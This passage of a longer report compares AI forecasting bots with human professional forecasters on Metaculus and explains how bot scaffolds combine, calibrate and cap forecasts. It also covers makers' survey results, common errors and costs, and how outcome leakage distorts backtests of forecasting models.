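Averaging probably helped the bots more because each had worked alone. The Pros had already seen one another's forecasts and arguments, so each Pro's answer included some of what the others knew, and combining the answers added less. On its own, GreeneiBot2, the best bot on the selection questions, scored −4.51 against the Pro team, about 3 points worse than the ten-bot team.

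The individual ranking therefore compares people who had nine expert colleagues with bots that had none. A Pro working alone would probably have scored lower. Metaculus could test this by asking some Pros to forecast without seeing the others' answers, or by letting the bots read one another's.

The individual bots have also been catching up. In mid-2025 the ten Pros took the top ten places, and the best bot, a simple one Metaculus built on OpenAI's o3, came 11th. In summer 2026, Wilson found that only four Pros beat every bot and bots took four of the top ten places. These individual rankings are less reliable than the team scores. In spring the first and last Pro were less than 7 points apart, and most of the Pros' averages had margins of error of 6 to 8 points.

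### Why a bigger team of bots did worse

In spring, bot teams of two to ten members did about equally well, scoring around −2 against the Pros. The team of four scored best, but the differences were too small to mean much. Accuracy fell as teams grew from ten to about 50 members, then levelled off.

In the summer, the ten best bots scored −0.26, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08, slightly worse than the bot team in the first match two years earlier.

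A few skilled bots have little or no effect on the median of a large team. Suppose ten good bots give an event an 80% chance and the other 264 say 60%. The median is 60%, as it would be without the good bots. Adding a less accurate forecaster improves a team only if the newcomer's mistakes differ enough from the others' to make up for the lower accuracy. Many bots don't meet that condition. In spring, over 60 of the 173 bots were Metaculus's own. Most of these ran the same prompt on different models, some of them quite weak. Bots this similar are likely to share mistakes, and taking the median doesn't remove shared mistakes.

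The bots that nearly matched the Pros in 2026 were therefore a small group with a good record. Picking a bot from the tournament at random, or averaging all the bots in it, would give much worse forecasts than the Pros'.

### What changed after mid-2025

The bot team's score improved by almost 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026. That is about four standard errors, so luck can't explain all of the improvement, but it probably explains some, because mid-2025 was the bots' worst season. Metaculus noted at the time that the bots' true level might have been about −15 throughout the first four matches, and a weighted average of the four scores gives the same figure. Measured from −15, the improvement was about 14 points.

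The series of Pro matches skips the autumn of 2025, so the results don't show whether the bots improved suddenly or over several months.

The mix of question types hardly affects the bots' score. The spring match had a smaller share of multiple-choice questions, their weakest type, but if the bots had kept their mid-2025 score on each type, they would still have scored about −18.7 on the spring mix.

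The questions may also have become easier. If the answers were closer to certain, both teams would have given similar forecasts, and all the differences between them would have shrunk. The spread of results on a single question fell from about 42 points to 18, though it would also have fallen if the bots had become better and so agreed with the Pros more often. Shrinking the mid-2025 score in the same proportion would turn −20 into about −9. That is still well outside the spring interval, so easier questions might explain part of the improvement but probably not all of it.

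The best evidence that the bots themselves improved is that older bots fell in the rankings when they kept competing. The o3 bot that came 11th in mid-2025, just behind the Pros, entered again in spring 2026 and missed the top 20, which included ten other bots. Metaculus's GPT-4o bot fell from fourth of 55 in the first season to 82nd of 96 in mid-2025. Metaculus changed that bot's prompt and search service slightly over the year, and a rank depends on how many others enter, but a fall that steep is hard to explain unless its competitors got better.

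The GPT-4o bot's decline also suggests that bots were improving before mid-2025, even though their score against the Pros was getting worse. Metaculus suggested that the score worsened because the new numerical and multiple-choice questions were hard for bots and because the Pros had been practising together. The Pros also had better AI tools, but those who were asked said that teamwork and borrowing one another's methods had helped them more.

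Better models gave only a modest gain in a direct comparison, although they are an obvious explanation for the later jump. Metaculus gives its simple bots the same prompt and runs them on the same questions, so the difference between two bots mostly reflects their models. In spring, the best of these bots, which ran GPT-5.1, beat the o3 bot by about 3 points a question, a difference within the margin of error. The leading teams may have gained more from newer models, since most of the top bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey used GPT-5.4, a later version.

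The makers' scaffolds probably improved as well. Until mid-2025, one of Metaculus's simple bots finished in the top six of every tournament and once won. In spring 2026, the best of these bots came 18th. According to Metaculus's *FutureEval*, a good scaffold is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying model. But makers often switch to a better model in the same season that they improve their scaffold, so these results can't separate the two effects.

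The competitors changed too. The number of bots rose from 96 to 173 and the prize pool from $30,000 to $50,000. Choosing the best ten from a larger field should produce a stronger team even if the average bot is no better. Only three bots, pgodzinai, manticAI and CumulativeBot, were on the team in both seasons. Three of the ten bots on the mid-2025 team were Metaculus's own simple bots, whose prompt didn't mention the upper and lower limits of numerical questions. None of Metaculus's bots were on the spring team, so part of the improvement on numerical questions may have come from replacing them.

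The Pros could also have changed, and a weaker or less practised team would narrow the gap without any improvement in AI. The spring ranking identifies the Pros only by letters, so it doesn't show how many had also played in 2025. But the Pros had three days for each question in spring instead of two, which should have helped them.

Metaculus could narrow these possibilities down by comparing the o3 bot with the Pros in both seasons. If the o3 bot was equally far behind in both, the newer bots would explain most of the bots' overall gain on the Pros. If the o3 bot also got closer, easier questions or weaker Pros would be a better explanation.

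Every match so far has used questions that resolve within months. The spring questions concerned events between January and May 2026, and the summer tournament was due to stop opening questions a few weeks before 1 September. Recent news and figures often narrow down the answer over such short periods, and a bot can search both quickly. They may help much less with events several years away, and neither team has been scored on questions about such events.

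## How the leading AI systems make a forecast

Most of the bots in these contests run on commercial LLMs such as GPT and Claude. The bots' makers add a scaffold, a program that runs searches, prompts the model for repeated forecasts and averages the results. A few companies also train their own forecasting models.

Metaculus's simple bots have hardly any scaffold. The program searches the news once, pastes a summary into a prompt of about 30 lines, runs the prompt five times and combines the five answers. The prompt, printed in full in Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results*, describes the model as a professional forecaster at a job interview. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one way the answer could turn out to be no and one way it could be yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra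 weight on the status quo, which is sensible advice for these tournaments, where 67% of the yes-or-no questions in spring 2026 resolved no.

More elaborate systems break the work into more steps, many of which are illustrated by an example in Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections, and in July 2026 Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system answered 7% five minutes later.

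### From the question to the evidence

A forecaster first has to establish what would count as a yes. Halving colds could mean half as many colds, or half as many people catching one in a given year. Alexander asked a human superforecaster, who gave 5–10%, depending on an ambiguity in the wording. Even a real halving might also be hard to prove, according to FutureSearch's answer, because the US doesn't routinely count colds and the pandemic distorted the baseline years.

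Tournament questions come with written rules and often a link to the official page that will determine the answer. GreeneiBot2, which won Metaculus's spring 2026 bot tournament, takes screenshots of those pages and passes them to GPT-5 or a tool that can operate a web browser.

Many systems then split the question into parts. Cassi's system writes sub-questions and a set of search queries, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In FutureSearch's forecast on colds, new products would have to work against more than 200 viruses, get through trials in time, and appeal to people who don't much mind having a cold. If three such conditions each had a 40% chance and were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.4³, or about 6%. But conditions like these often go together, since people are more likely to use a spray that works well. Simply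 multiplying the chances would then give too low a forecast.

The systems then search for information. Within two minutes, FutureSearch's system had started three subagents (extra copies of a model, each with its own task) and read 16 websites. Among other things, it researched whether a standard for cleaning indoor air could spread to ordinary homes. Its final answer cited 212 sources. GreeneiBot2 also runs several searches at once, using the news service AskNews, the search company Perplexity and GPT-5's own web search.

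The better systems search repeatedly, using what they have just read to decide what to look up next. A single search may find an article about petrol prices but miss the latest weekly figure, which the forecast needs. Metaculus rates the evidence for repeated searching as strong, although much of it comes from one system, the AIA Forecaster, and from bot makers' impressions.

Cassi's system filters the results for relevance and date. Recent news matters most for a question that resolves in a few weeks, but some of the best evidence for the question on colds was old: 50 years of failed work on vaccines, and the modest drop in rhinovirus infections during the pandemic lockdowns. A filter that always selected newer articles over older ones would have removed this evidence.

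Base rates also come from old evidence. One bot maker quoted in Metaculus' *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers Spring 2026* built a library of past frequencies for different types of question. The program gives the model a base rate before it sees any news, and limits how far the model can move from it. The maker called this the biggest single improvement. The limit keeps the model from overreacting to headlines, but it can also keep it from reacting enough. If the base rate is 5% and the limit is 20 percentage points, the forecast can't go above 25% even if the government announces that the event will happen tomorrow.

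### From the evidence to one probability

An LLM can give different answers to the same prompt, so most systems run the prompt several times and combine the answers. Suppose five runs on the colds question gave 4%, 6%, 6%, 9% and 15%. The median is 6% and the mean is 8%. Some makers average the log odds instead, which gives 7% here. The choice of method matters more when one run is far from the rest, because that run can move the mean a long way but barely affects the median.

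nostreambot, the best open-source bot in the spring tournament, takes the median of models from several companies. Its maker, Jan Flatley-Feldman, included xAI's Grok because its forecasts are less correlated with the others'. The models are then less likely to share mistakes than repeated runs of a single model would be.

Cassi's system also uses several models, but another LLM then analyses their reasoning and produces the final forecast. Such a reviewer can reject an answer based on a misreading of the rules, even if most of the models made the same mistake, but it can also accept a bad argument because it is well written. One maker in the spring survey tried having Claude Opus combine the forecasts and found it no more reliable than taking the median. Another used a stronger model only when the first few models' forecasts differed sharply.

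Numerical questions need more than one probability. In the spring tournament, Metaculus asked for the average US price of petrol in April 2026. A bot might estimate a 10% chance of a price below $3.60 a gallon, a 50% chance of one below $3.90 and a 90% chance of one below $4.30. The program has to turn those three points into a complete curve that never goes down, because any price below $3.60 is also below $3.90. nostreambot does this with a standard smoothing method called PCHIP. GreeneiBot2 builds its own curves and checks them against Metaculus's rules before submitting.

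Alexander also asked Preseen's system the colds question, and it gave 8.8%. The two companies' forecasts are close to each other and to the superforecaster's, but the two systems probably read many of the same web pages. Nobody can score any of the three forecasts until 2040.

### Platt scaling, extremizing and caps

Some systems adjust the combined forecast with a formula, usually Platt scaling. It works with log odds, also called the logit. The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.85 and 30% becomes −0.85. The adjusted probability p′ is given by

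logit(p′) = a·logit(p) + b

With a = 1.5 and b = 0, the logit of 70% rises from 0.85 to 1.27, which converts back to about 78%. The same values move 30% to 22%, and would move FutureSearch's 7% to 2%. If a is below 1, forecasts move towards 50%, so a = 0.7 turns 90% into 82%. The term b moves every forecast in the same direction. With a = 1 and b = −0.3, a forecast of 50% becomes 43%, which helps if a system's probabilities tend to be too high.

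A developer takes a system's past forecasts and finds the values of a and b that would have given them the best score. When Metaculus tried this on bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025, their Brier scores improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. Metaculus calls these gains small, but 0.016 is close to the 0.020 gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters on ForecastBench in October 2025.

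Extremizing means setting a above 1. It suits forecasts based on different evidence, like those of the Good Judgment Project's volunteers. Five runs of one model on the same news summary share almost all their evidence, so their agreement on 70% is not a good reason to go higher. If a bot's 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, moving them to 78% lowers its Metaculus log score by about 1.8 points a question. Moving well-calibrated forecasts of 95% to 99% lowers it by more than 3.

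Bot makers disagree about whether such adjustments help. One stopped using them halfway through the spring season because they seemed to distort the original forecasts. Another tried extremizing and dropped it, while a third said that calibrating the model's answers had worked. In the spring survey, bots that extremized tended to score lower, though this could be due to luck. These reports don't contradict the gain from Platt scaling, because fitting a and b to past results can move an overconfident bot's forecasts towards 50%, whereas extremizing always moves them away from it.

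A cap is simpler. The maker sets limits, such as 2% and 98%, and the program never submits anything more extreme. Suppose a bot's forecast is 0.1% and the cap raises it to 2%. If the event doesn't happen, the cap lowers the bot's score by about 2 points. If it does happen, the cap raises the score by 300. The cap therefore improves the average score if more than about one in 160 events given a 0.1% chance actually happen. A bot that sometimes misreads a question could easily be wrong that often.

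### What the makers have published

| System | Gathering evidence | Reaching a forecast | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus's simple bots | One search | One prompt, run five times | Code and prompt |
| nostreambot | AskNews and Grok's search | Median of several companies' models | Code |
| GreeneiBot2 | Several searches at once, plus screenshots of official pages | Combination of several runs | The maker's overview |
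| Cassi | Sub-questions, searches, filter for date and relevance | Several models, then an LLM that analyses their reasoning | FRI's outline |
| Torchcast | Several agents | Several "forecasting perspectives", then a final estimate | A few sentences the company gave FRI |

Anyone can run the first two systems, but the only evidence of how the other three work is what their makers have said. Torchcast, the leader on ForecastBench's preliminary board in July, told FRI that it combines commercial LLMs with models it trained itself. The description leaves out what each agent does and how the system settles disagreements between them. FRI's outline of Cassi's system omits the names of the models it uses.

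Secret methods don't weaken the evidence that these systems forecast well, because the scores are public, but they make it hard to tell why the systems do well. Even a full description of a winning bot wouldn't show why it won, because some of its parts may do nothing or even hurt its forecasts. Metaculus notes this about GreeneiBot2 when sharing the maker's overview of the bot.

### Models and scaffolds

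Until mid-2025, the choice of model mattered most. Metaculus's simple bot running o1 won the bot tournament in early 2025, and Wilson and Bash concluded that the scaffold (prompts and other infrastructure) added only marginal gains. They noted that most competitors had avoided o1 because it was expensive. The tournament therefore mostly compared a strong model in a simple scaffold with weaker models in better scaffolds, so it couldn't show how much a good scaffold would add to o1. In another contest, with 2,975 mostly human entrants, GreeneiBot2 came ninth and the simple o1 bot came 11th, according to *Open Thread 419* on Alexander's blog.

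Models also tend to forecast better when they reason longer before answering. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, with the same prompt. All eight scored better at the higher setting. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points at the higher setting and 4.6 at the standard one when scored against Metaculus's other simple bots.

By autumn 2025, 34 of the 39 bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey were using a leading model. Metaculus found that scaffolds made a much larger difference once everyone had good models. The top five bots with scaffolds beat a simple bot on a comparable model by 5 to 11 points a question. The leading models had been improving by about 0.9 points a month. From these figures, Metaculus estimated that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of progress in the models.

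Dividing 5 and 11 by 0.9 gives a range of six to twelve months, with a midpoint of nine. That range is probably too high for an ordinary scaffold, because Metaculus measured the five bots that had done best, and some of them were probably lucky. Most scaffolds seem to add little. In spring 2026, Metaculus's best simple bot finished behind 17 outside bots but ahead of the other 94. Some of those 94 had worse models or skipped questions, but many had taken far more work to build.

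The nine-month estimate is also becoming outdated. In July, several people in the field told Alexander that it was too low. By November, he estimated that specialized systems were about six months ahead of general models, but he didn't say how he got that figure.

FutureSearch's own tests give some support to the idea that the lead is shrinking. In the summer of 2026, FutureSearch tested newer models on 2,015 yes-or-no questions that had already resolved, letting each model search a saved copy of the web:

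| System | Brier score |
|---|---|
| FutureSearch's combined system | 0.112 |
| Claude Opus 5, highest effort | 0.116 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, highest effort | 0.130 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 0.137 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium effort | 0.139 |

The combined system, which merges forecasts from several runs, beat the best single model by only 0.004. Its lead was 0.011 in FutureSearch's previous test, published in April, but the two tests used different questions, so the results are only roughly comparable. The lead over a single model reflects only the value of combining runs, since every model already had FutureSearch's search tools.

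Going from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 improved the score by 0.014, over three times as much as combining runs did. Some of that gain may come from Opus 5's more recent training data, which runs up to about the time the questions were asked. Newer models don't always score better. GPT-6 Astra did no better than the older Opus 4.8, and its small lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could be luck. But FutureSearch ran GPT-6 Astra at low effort, and Metaculus's eight pairs suggest it would have done better at higher effort.

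Live results from the summer are consistent with the best specialized systems performing about equally well. In Metaculus's summer bot tournament, FutureSearch's bot came second of 284 with 5,784 points, 20 behind laertes. In November, more than two months after de Neufville's provisional table, FutureSearch's page also listed laertes first in the summer Metaculus Cup, ahead of every human entrant. The page takes its standings from Metaculus.

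### What the surveys of bot makers found

Metaculus surveys bot makers about their methods and compares their answers with their bots' scores. The autumn 2025 survey covered 29 prize winners and ten others. *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* reports on the spring 2026 survey, which 58 makers answered. It analyses the 48 makers whose bots competed in the main tournament, and calculates correlations for the 42 bots that answered at least 100 questions.

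A correlation of +1 would mean that a practice and a high score always went together, and 0 means no relationship.

| Practice | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Explicit base rates | +0.38, among winners | +0.02 |
| Capping forecasts | +0.48, among winners | −0.03 |
| More LLM calls per question | Winners about 28, others 7 | +0.20 |
| Looking up similar questions | 34% of winners, none of the others | +0.34 |
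| More hours of development | +0.08 | +0.32 |

In autumn, seven of the top 15 winners capped their forecasts, compared with four of the other 14. Six of the top 15 used base rates, compared with one of the others. Both differences nearly disappeared in spring. The autumn differences depended on very few people, and would have been small if three of the top winners had answered differently.

The spring results don't show that base rates are useless either. With about 40 bots, a measured correlation of 0.02 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.29 to +0.33. Makers may also mean different things by "explicit base rates", and a bot can use base rates badly. A model may work out a base rate without being told to, in which case bots with and without the instruction would score about the same.

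Metaculus tested 33 practices in spring. Four had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce one or two, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The strongest result was for using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast (correlation +0.42, p = 0.007). Using a Claude Opus model had a correlation of about zero.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that a practice improves forecasts. A maker with more money can afford more LLM calls, more research sources and a better model, so all three may correlate with high scores even if only the model matters. Only winners had to fill in the survey, to receive their prizes, so 62% of the makers in the spring analysis had won money, compared with 28% of all participants. The autumn figure for research sources uses total scores, which also depend on how many questions a bot answered. A careful maker may both connect more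 sources and miss fewer questions.

Looking up similar questions is one of the few practices linked to good results in both seasons. In spring, this included checking prediction markets, so some of the bots that did it may have gained by using a crowd's forecast rather than by reasoning better.

Controlled comparisons are better evidence, and Metaculus has run a few. In spring, eleven of its simple bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, but searched in different ways. The best two, which used Perplexity and AskNews, averaged 3.5 and 3.2 points, and no search service was clearly the best. The AskNews bot's margin of error even overlapped with that of a bot that did no research. DeepSeek-R1 was an old model by then, and it may have made poor use of what it read. But in a small live test of the AIA Forecaster, removing search made the Brier score 3.6 times as high.

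Metaculus also used a program to rewrite GPT-4.1's prompt so that the model's forecasts would come closer to the Community Prediction. They did come closer, but on about 350 live questions in autumn 2025 the new prompt averaged 2.8 points, compared with 4.7 for the original.

Metaculus advises makers to work on research more than on reasoning, and to add good tools for reading web pages. The spring correlations give this advice some support, and many makers agree with it from experience. The advice is reasonable, but neither survey is strong enough to confirm it.

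### Typical errors

One bot maker wrote that being a top bot "still primarily requires limiting mistakes". The log score penalizes big mistakes heavily, and many of the worst mistakes have little to do with judgment.

Some errors come from missing information. Official statistics are often on the kind of JavaScript pages that, as de Neufville noted, give agents trouble. A bot that can't open the page may use an older figure from a news story without any sign that something is wrong. Using screenshots, as GreeneiBot2 does, is one way around this problem. One maker said that many of his bot's mistakes came from not having the latest value, or from underestimating how much it could change.

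> 

Bots also mistake open questions for settled ones. Suppose Metaculus asks in mid-January whether a country will test a missile before 1 April, counting only tests after the question opens. The country tested one on 5 January. A bot finds the news, treats the question as already settled and forecasts 99%. If there is no further test before 1 April, the bot scores about 440 points less than a forecaster who said 20%. One bot maker lost 90 points to a mistake of this kind. Metaculus's standard prompt guards against it by stating that the criteria "have not yet been satisfied".

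The same misreading of a question's rules can affect every run. One developer had built several forecasters to be nearly independent, but they all made the same silly assumption about what would count.

Other errors are ordinary software bugs. nostreambot lost 80 points on one question because of a units error, the kind where a program answers in thousands when the question asks for millions. It lost about 150 more by missing ten questions. Another bot maker's biggest problem was the parser, the code that extracts the final number from the model's written answer.

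Overconfidence is harder to fix. One bot maker switched to Claude Opus 4.6 halfway through the spring season and blamed a poor result on the model's overconfidence. Bots using that model scored slightly better than average in the survey, which doesn't support a general problem with it. A model may be overconfident with only some prompts, which is a reason to recheck calibration after every change.

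Adding parts can make a bot worse. One maker came 20th in autumn with a fairly simple bot. For spring he added extremizing, a blend with the Community Prediction, more searches and a rule against forecasting when the bot's research was too thin. He fell to about 63rd. Because he changed everything at once, he can't tell which change caused the drop, but he suspects that the rule made the bot miss questions. Another maker began with 13 LLM roles, including a proponent, an opponent and several analysts, and found that two models did just as well for less money.

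### Time and cost

Alexander's AI forecast on colds took five minutes and cost him $8 in credits. He says hiring human superforecasters for such a question could take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. The AI forecast is cheap enough for someone who is just curious about a news story, but a team of people would also discuss the question and explain their disagreements.

Tournament bots usually cost less. In the autumn survey, the top 15 winners spent about $1.40 a question and the other winners about $0.50. At $1.40, answering all 297 questions in the spring tournament would cost about $415, which a hobbyist can afford. Seven of the top ten bots in that tournament came from hobbyists.

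Published costs don't all cover the same things. Alexander's $8 is the price a customer pays. FutureSearch's benchmark figures cover the forecasting model and its helpers, but leave out search fees, hosting and the LLM calls that prepare search results for the model to read. Those calls made up 15% to 77% of the LLM bill, so at the upper end the full LLM bill would be more than four times the published figure.

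Costs can also affect accuracy. One bot maker added an expensive reasoning model that used up the day's budget in about four questions. For the rest of the day the bot submitted 50% on everything, without warning. A 50% forecast would lose about 59 points on a question where the other forecasters had given the right answer 90%. The maker also found that two thirds of the money was going on practice questions that didn't count.

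Frequent updating increases the cost fastest. Running a full $8 forecast every day on 50 questions that each stay open for 60 days would cost $24,000, nearly five times the Metaculus Cup's prize pool. Even at $1.40 per forecast, it would cost $4,200. A developer who wants to keep forecasts current has good reason to run a cheap daily check for news and repeat the full research only when something has changed.

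## Training and testing AI on questions already resolved

A bot maker who changes a prompt or a search tool needs to know whether the forecasts improved, but live tournaments can take years to show a small gain. In a backtest, the maker gives the system thousands of questions that have already resolved, hides everything published after some past date, and gets the scores the same day.

Researchers can also use past questions to train a model to forecast. In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues at Berkeley trained a version of GPT-4 that had no information from after mid-2023. They ran it on questions that had resolved since then and restricted its news searches by date. They then picked out the reasoning that had led to good forecasts and trained the model to produce more like it. This gave them thousands of training questions without waiting years for answers (Astral Codex Ten, *Mantic Monday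 3/11/24*, 2024).

Training and testing on resolved questions works only if the system has no information about the outcomes. If such information reaches the model, which is called leakage, a poor forecaster can look excellent. Leakage can occur through the model's training data, search results, or the choice of questions.

### How outcomes leak into a backtest

Developers publish a cutoff date for each model's training data as a guide for users, but they don't guarantee it. OpenAI gives October 2023 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) told that model its cutoff was November 2023, and it then described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. The description may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. The only safe test questions are those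 resolved after a model's release, and there are few of these for the newest models.

Search engines leak more later information, even when results are filtered by date. For *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for pages from before each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions opened. They collected about 100 pages per question and had an LLM rate how much later information each page revealed. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the question opened, and for 41%, at least one page directly revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo was worse, at 81% and 55%.

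One question from November 2021 asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a 2017 missile database that its editors had updated through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article shown beside a list of related stories, one of which reported a launch in December 2023. A page can also reveal the answer by leaving an event out. For example, a timeline of US–Iran conflict that runs to 2025 and mentions no war shows that there was no war by 2024.

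El Lahib and colleagues then gave the model gpt-oss-120b different sets of these pages for 93 questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 0.108 with pages that gave away major information or the answer. They had chosen questions for which Google searches had turned up the answer, so leakage would help less on an average question.

Better date filters wouldn't solve the whole problem, because search engines rank old pages by what people now find important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, pages about the city's Institute of Virology ranked high, though the institute became famous only with the pandemic.

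The choice of questions can reveal answers even to a model with no search tool. Suppose a tester in 2025 uses a question from 2021 that asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question has already resolved, the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of Halawi's questions and at least 10% of those in another dataset had resolved early in this way.

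Questions that an LLM writes from old news stories have a related fault, because reporters mostly write about things that happened. One dataset asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand. On yes-or-no questions from that dataset, even simple classifiers were right more than 80% of the time.

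### Telling a model to forget

A tester short of recent questions might use older ones and tell the model to ignore what it knows about them. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on nine models with 477 Metaculus questions, 201 that had resolved before every model's cutoff and 276 that had resolved after all of them. The models were told to use only knowledge from before 2023. If they could obey, they should have done about equally well on both sets.

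The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the two sets. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the press covers elections and wars so heavily that models learn the outcomes thoroughly. Early forecasts by Metaculus users had Brier scores of 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on the newer one, so the older questions weren't much easier.

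Leakage was sometimes obvious. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023, citing the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' ratification of the application, which happened after the cutoff it had been given. But about 98% of the models' explanations didn't mention later events, and the forecasts were still too good. Models trained to reason at length mentioned later events least often but had the largest gaps, so reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to check for leakage.

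### How much a small leak is worth

The usual check on a backtest compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, applied this check to five leading models, using only questions that had resolved after each model's cutoff so that none could have memorized the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions. This advantage is probably legitimate, because a model's information about the world is most current just before its training data ends and gradually goes out of date.

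Some of the gap that Li and colleagues measured may therefore come from more recent background knowledge rather than remembered answers. Their conclusion holds either way, because they instructed the models to ignore that knowledge too.

Zhang and Stadie also worked out why small leaks matter. If a leak moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from its original value to the outcome, the error shrinks to (1 − w) times its former size, and the Brier score to (1 − w)² times. For example, a model that would give 40% to an event without a leak scores 0.36 if the event happens. A vague memory of the outcome that moves the forecast halfway, to 70%, cuts the score to 0.09, which is three quarters of the improvement a full leak would bring.

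To measure the effect, they trained two copies of one model on the same text, including made-up news articles about 988 forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's articles. Leaving the outcomes in improved the Brier score by about 0.01 with one article per question and by 0.063 with 64. Leakage helped most on the hardest fifth of the questions, where the gain was about 13 times as large as on the easiest fifth.

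Tests for leakage in commercial models showed a clear sign of it only in GPT-5.5, whose score got worse by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. The other models may still have leakage, because the tests could reliably detect only leaks worth about 0.05 or more. GPT-4.5 trailed the superforecasters on ForecastBench by 0.020 in October 2025, so a leak too small to detect could easily hide a gap of that size.

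### The 539 system

In September 2024, Phan, Zeng and colleagues announced a bot called FiveThirtyNine (539) in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*. It was GPT-4o with a long prompt and a news search. On 177 past Metaculus questions, its accuracy was 87.7%, with a margin of error of 1.4 points, compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. They called it superhuman, arguing that a crowd forecasts better than nearly any one person.

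The bot's Brier score was initially worse than the crowd's, at 0.0999 to 0.0952. Platt scaling improved it to 0.0934, better than the crowd's. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* objected that a fair test would recalibrate the crowd's forecasts too. The objection is right, although FutureSearch sells AI forecasts and acknowledges that a simple bot this good would make much of its work obsolete.

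Halawi then ran the bot's code on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141, so the bot's score was about halfway between the crowd's and that of someone who always answers 50%. His test was informal, and one commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the announcement on the forum LessWrong, wanted someone else to repeat it before trusting the figure.

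There were also signs of leakage in the original test. Phan and colleagues had assumed that GPT-4o had no information from after October 2023, but Halawi found that it could name the person who became speaker of the US House at the end of that month, which was the subject of one of the Metaculus questions. Another critic searched Google for one of the announcement's examples, an Israeli attack on Iran, with a cutoff of October 2023. The top result was an article that Google dated to August 2022 but that contained updates from April 2024. The bot's code did check the dates given on the pages themselves, but those are often wrong.

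The bot also made elementary mistakes, such as giving Iran a 35% chance of having a nuclear weapon before 2030 but only a 30% chance of having one before 2040. Its claimed lead was only 0.0018, less than a fifth of the improvement from one leaked article per question in Zhang and Stadie's experiment, so the 177 questions are no real evidence that 539 matched the crowd.

### The AIA Forecaster

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, made a much more careful claim. They built their system at the hedge fund Bridgewater. Ten agents search and forecast separately, a supervisor runs further searches on whatever they disagree about, and Platt scaling then makes the result more extreme. They tested it on the questions that ForecastBench's superforecasters had answered in July 2024, and on two sets of their own:

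| Test | Questions | AIA Forecaster | Superforecasters | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, July 2024 round | 498 | 0.1076 | 0.1110 | |
| Same benchmark, updated to August 2025 | 602 | 0.1099 | 0.1152 | |
| Market questions from the July 2024 round | 76 | 0.0753 | 0.0740 | 0.0965 |
| Busy prediction markets, spring 2025 | 1,610 | 0.1258 | | 0.1106 |
| Live markets, August 2025 | 64 | 0.1002 | | 0.1111 |

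In the top row, the system scored about 0.108 and the superforecasters about 0.111, a lead that could easily be luck (p = 0.15). The lead also depends on the mix of questions, since 422 of the 498 were dataset questions. If market questions counted for half, as they do on ForecastBench's own leaderboard, the lead would shrink from 0.0034 to about 0.0015. Without Platt scaling, the system scored 0.1125 and was slightly behind. But when Alur and colleagues also recalibrated the superforecasters' forecasts, with the setting that gave those forecasts their best score, the system stayed ahead.

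They also used an LLM to look for leakage and estimated that 1.65% of search results revealed something from after the cutoff. They then scored the system without its final steps for reconciling and correcting the forecasts. Removing every forecast the LLM had flagged made this score worse by only 0.0002, and replacing the forecasts on heavily flagged questions with 50% made it worse by 0.0007.

These checks are reassuring but incomplete. A manual check of 502 search results found 25 real leaks, nine of which the LLM had missed. The LLM also wouldn't flag a genuinely old article that ranked high only because of later events. Even a low leak rate per result can add up. If an agent team reads 50 results on a question and leaks are independent, the chance that at least one result leaks is 56%. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, but the lead is so small that even a minor leak could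 account for it.

Leaked information can make a model appear to beat the market. Alur and colleagues tested several models on questions from busy prediction markets, and gpt-oss-120b scored 0.1076, better than the market and every other model. They then found that 17% of its news searches had returned leaked information, affecting 57% of the questions, and called the result a "mirage". The model had been better than the others at exploiting leaks.

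Any leak would probably have helped the AI system, as in the *Financial Times* test on interest rates, so the AIA Forecaster's loss to the market on 1,610 questions is more informative than its tie with the superforecasters. Its forecasts may still have contained information that was missing from the market price. A mixture of roughly two thirds market price and one third AIA forecast scored 0.106, slightly better than the market's 0.111, but a few leaks could explain the improvement.

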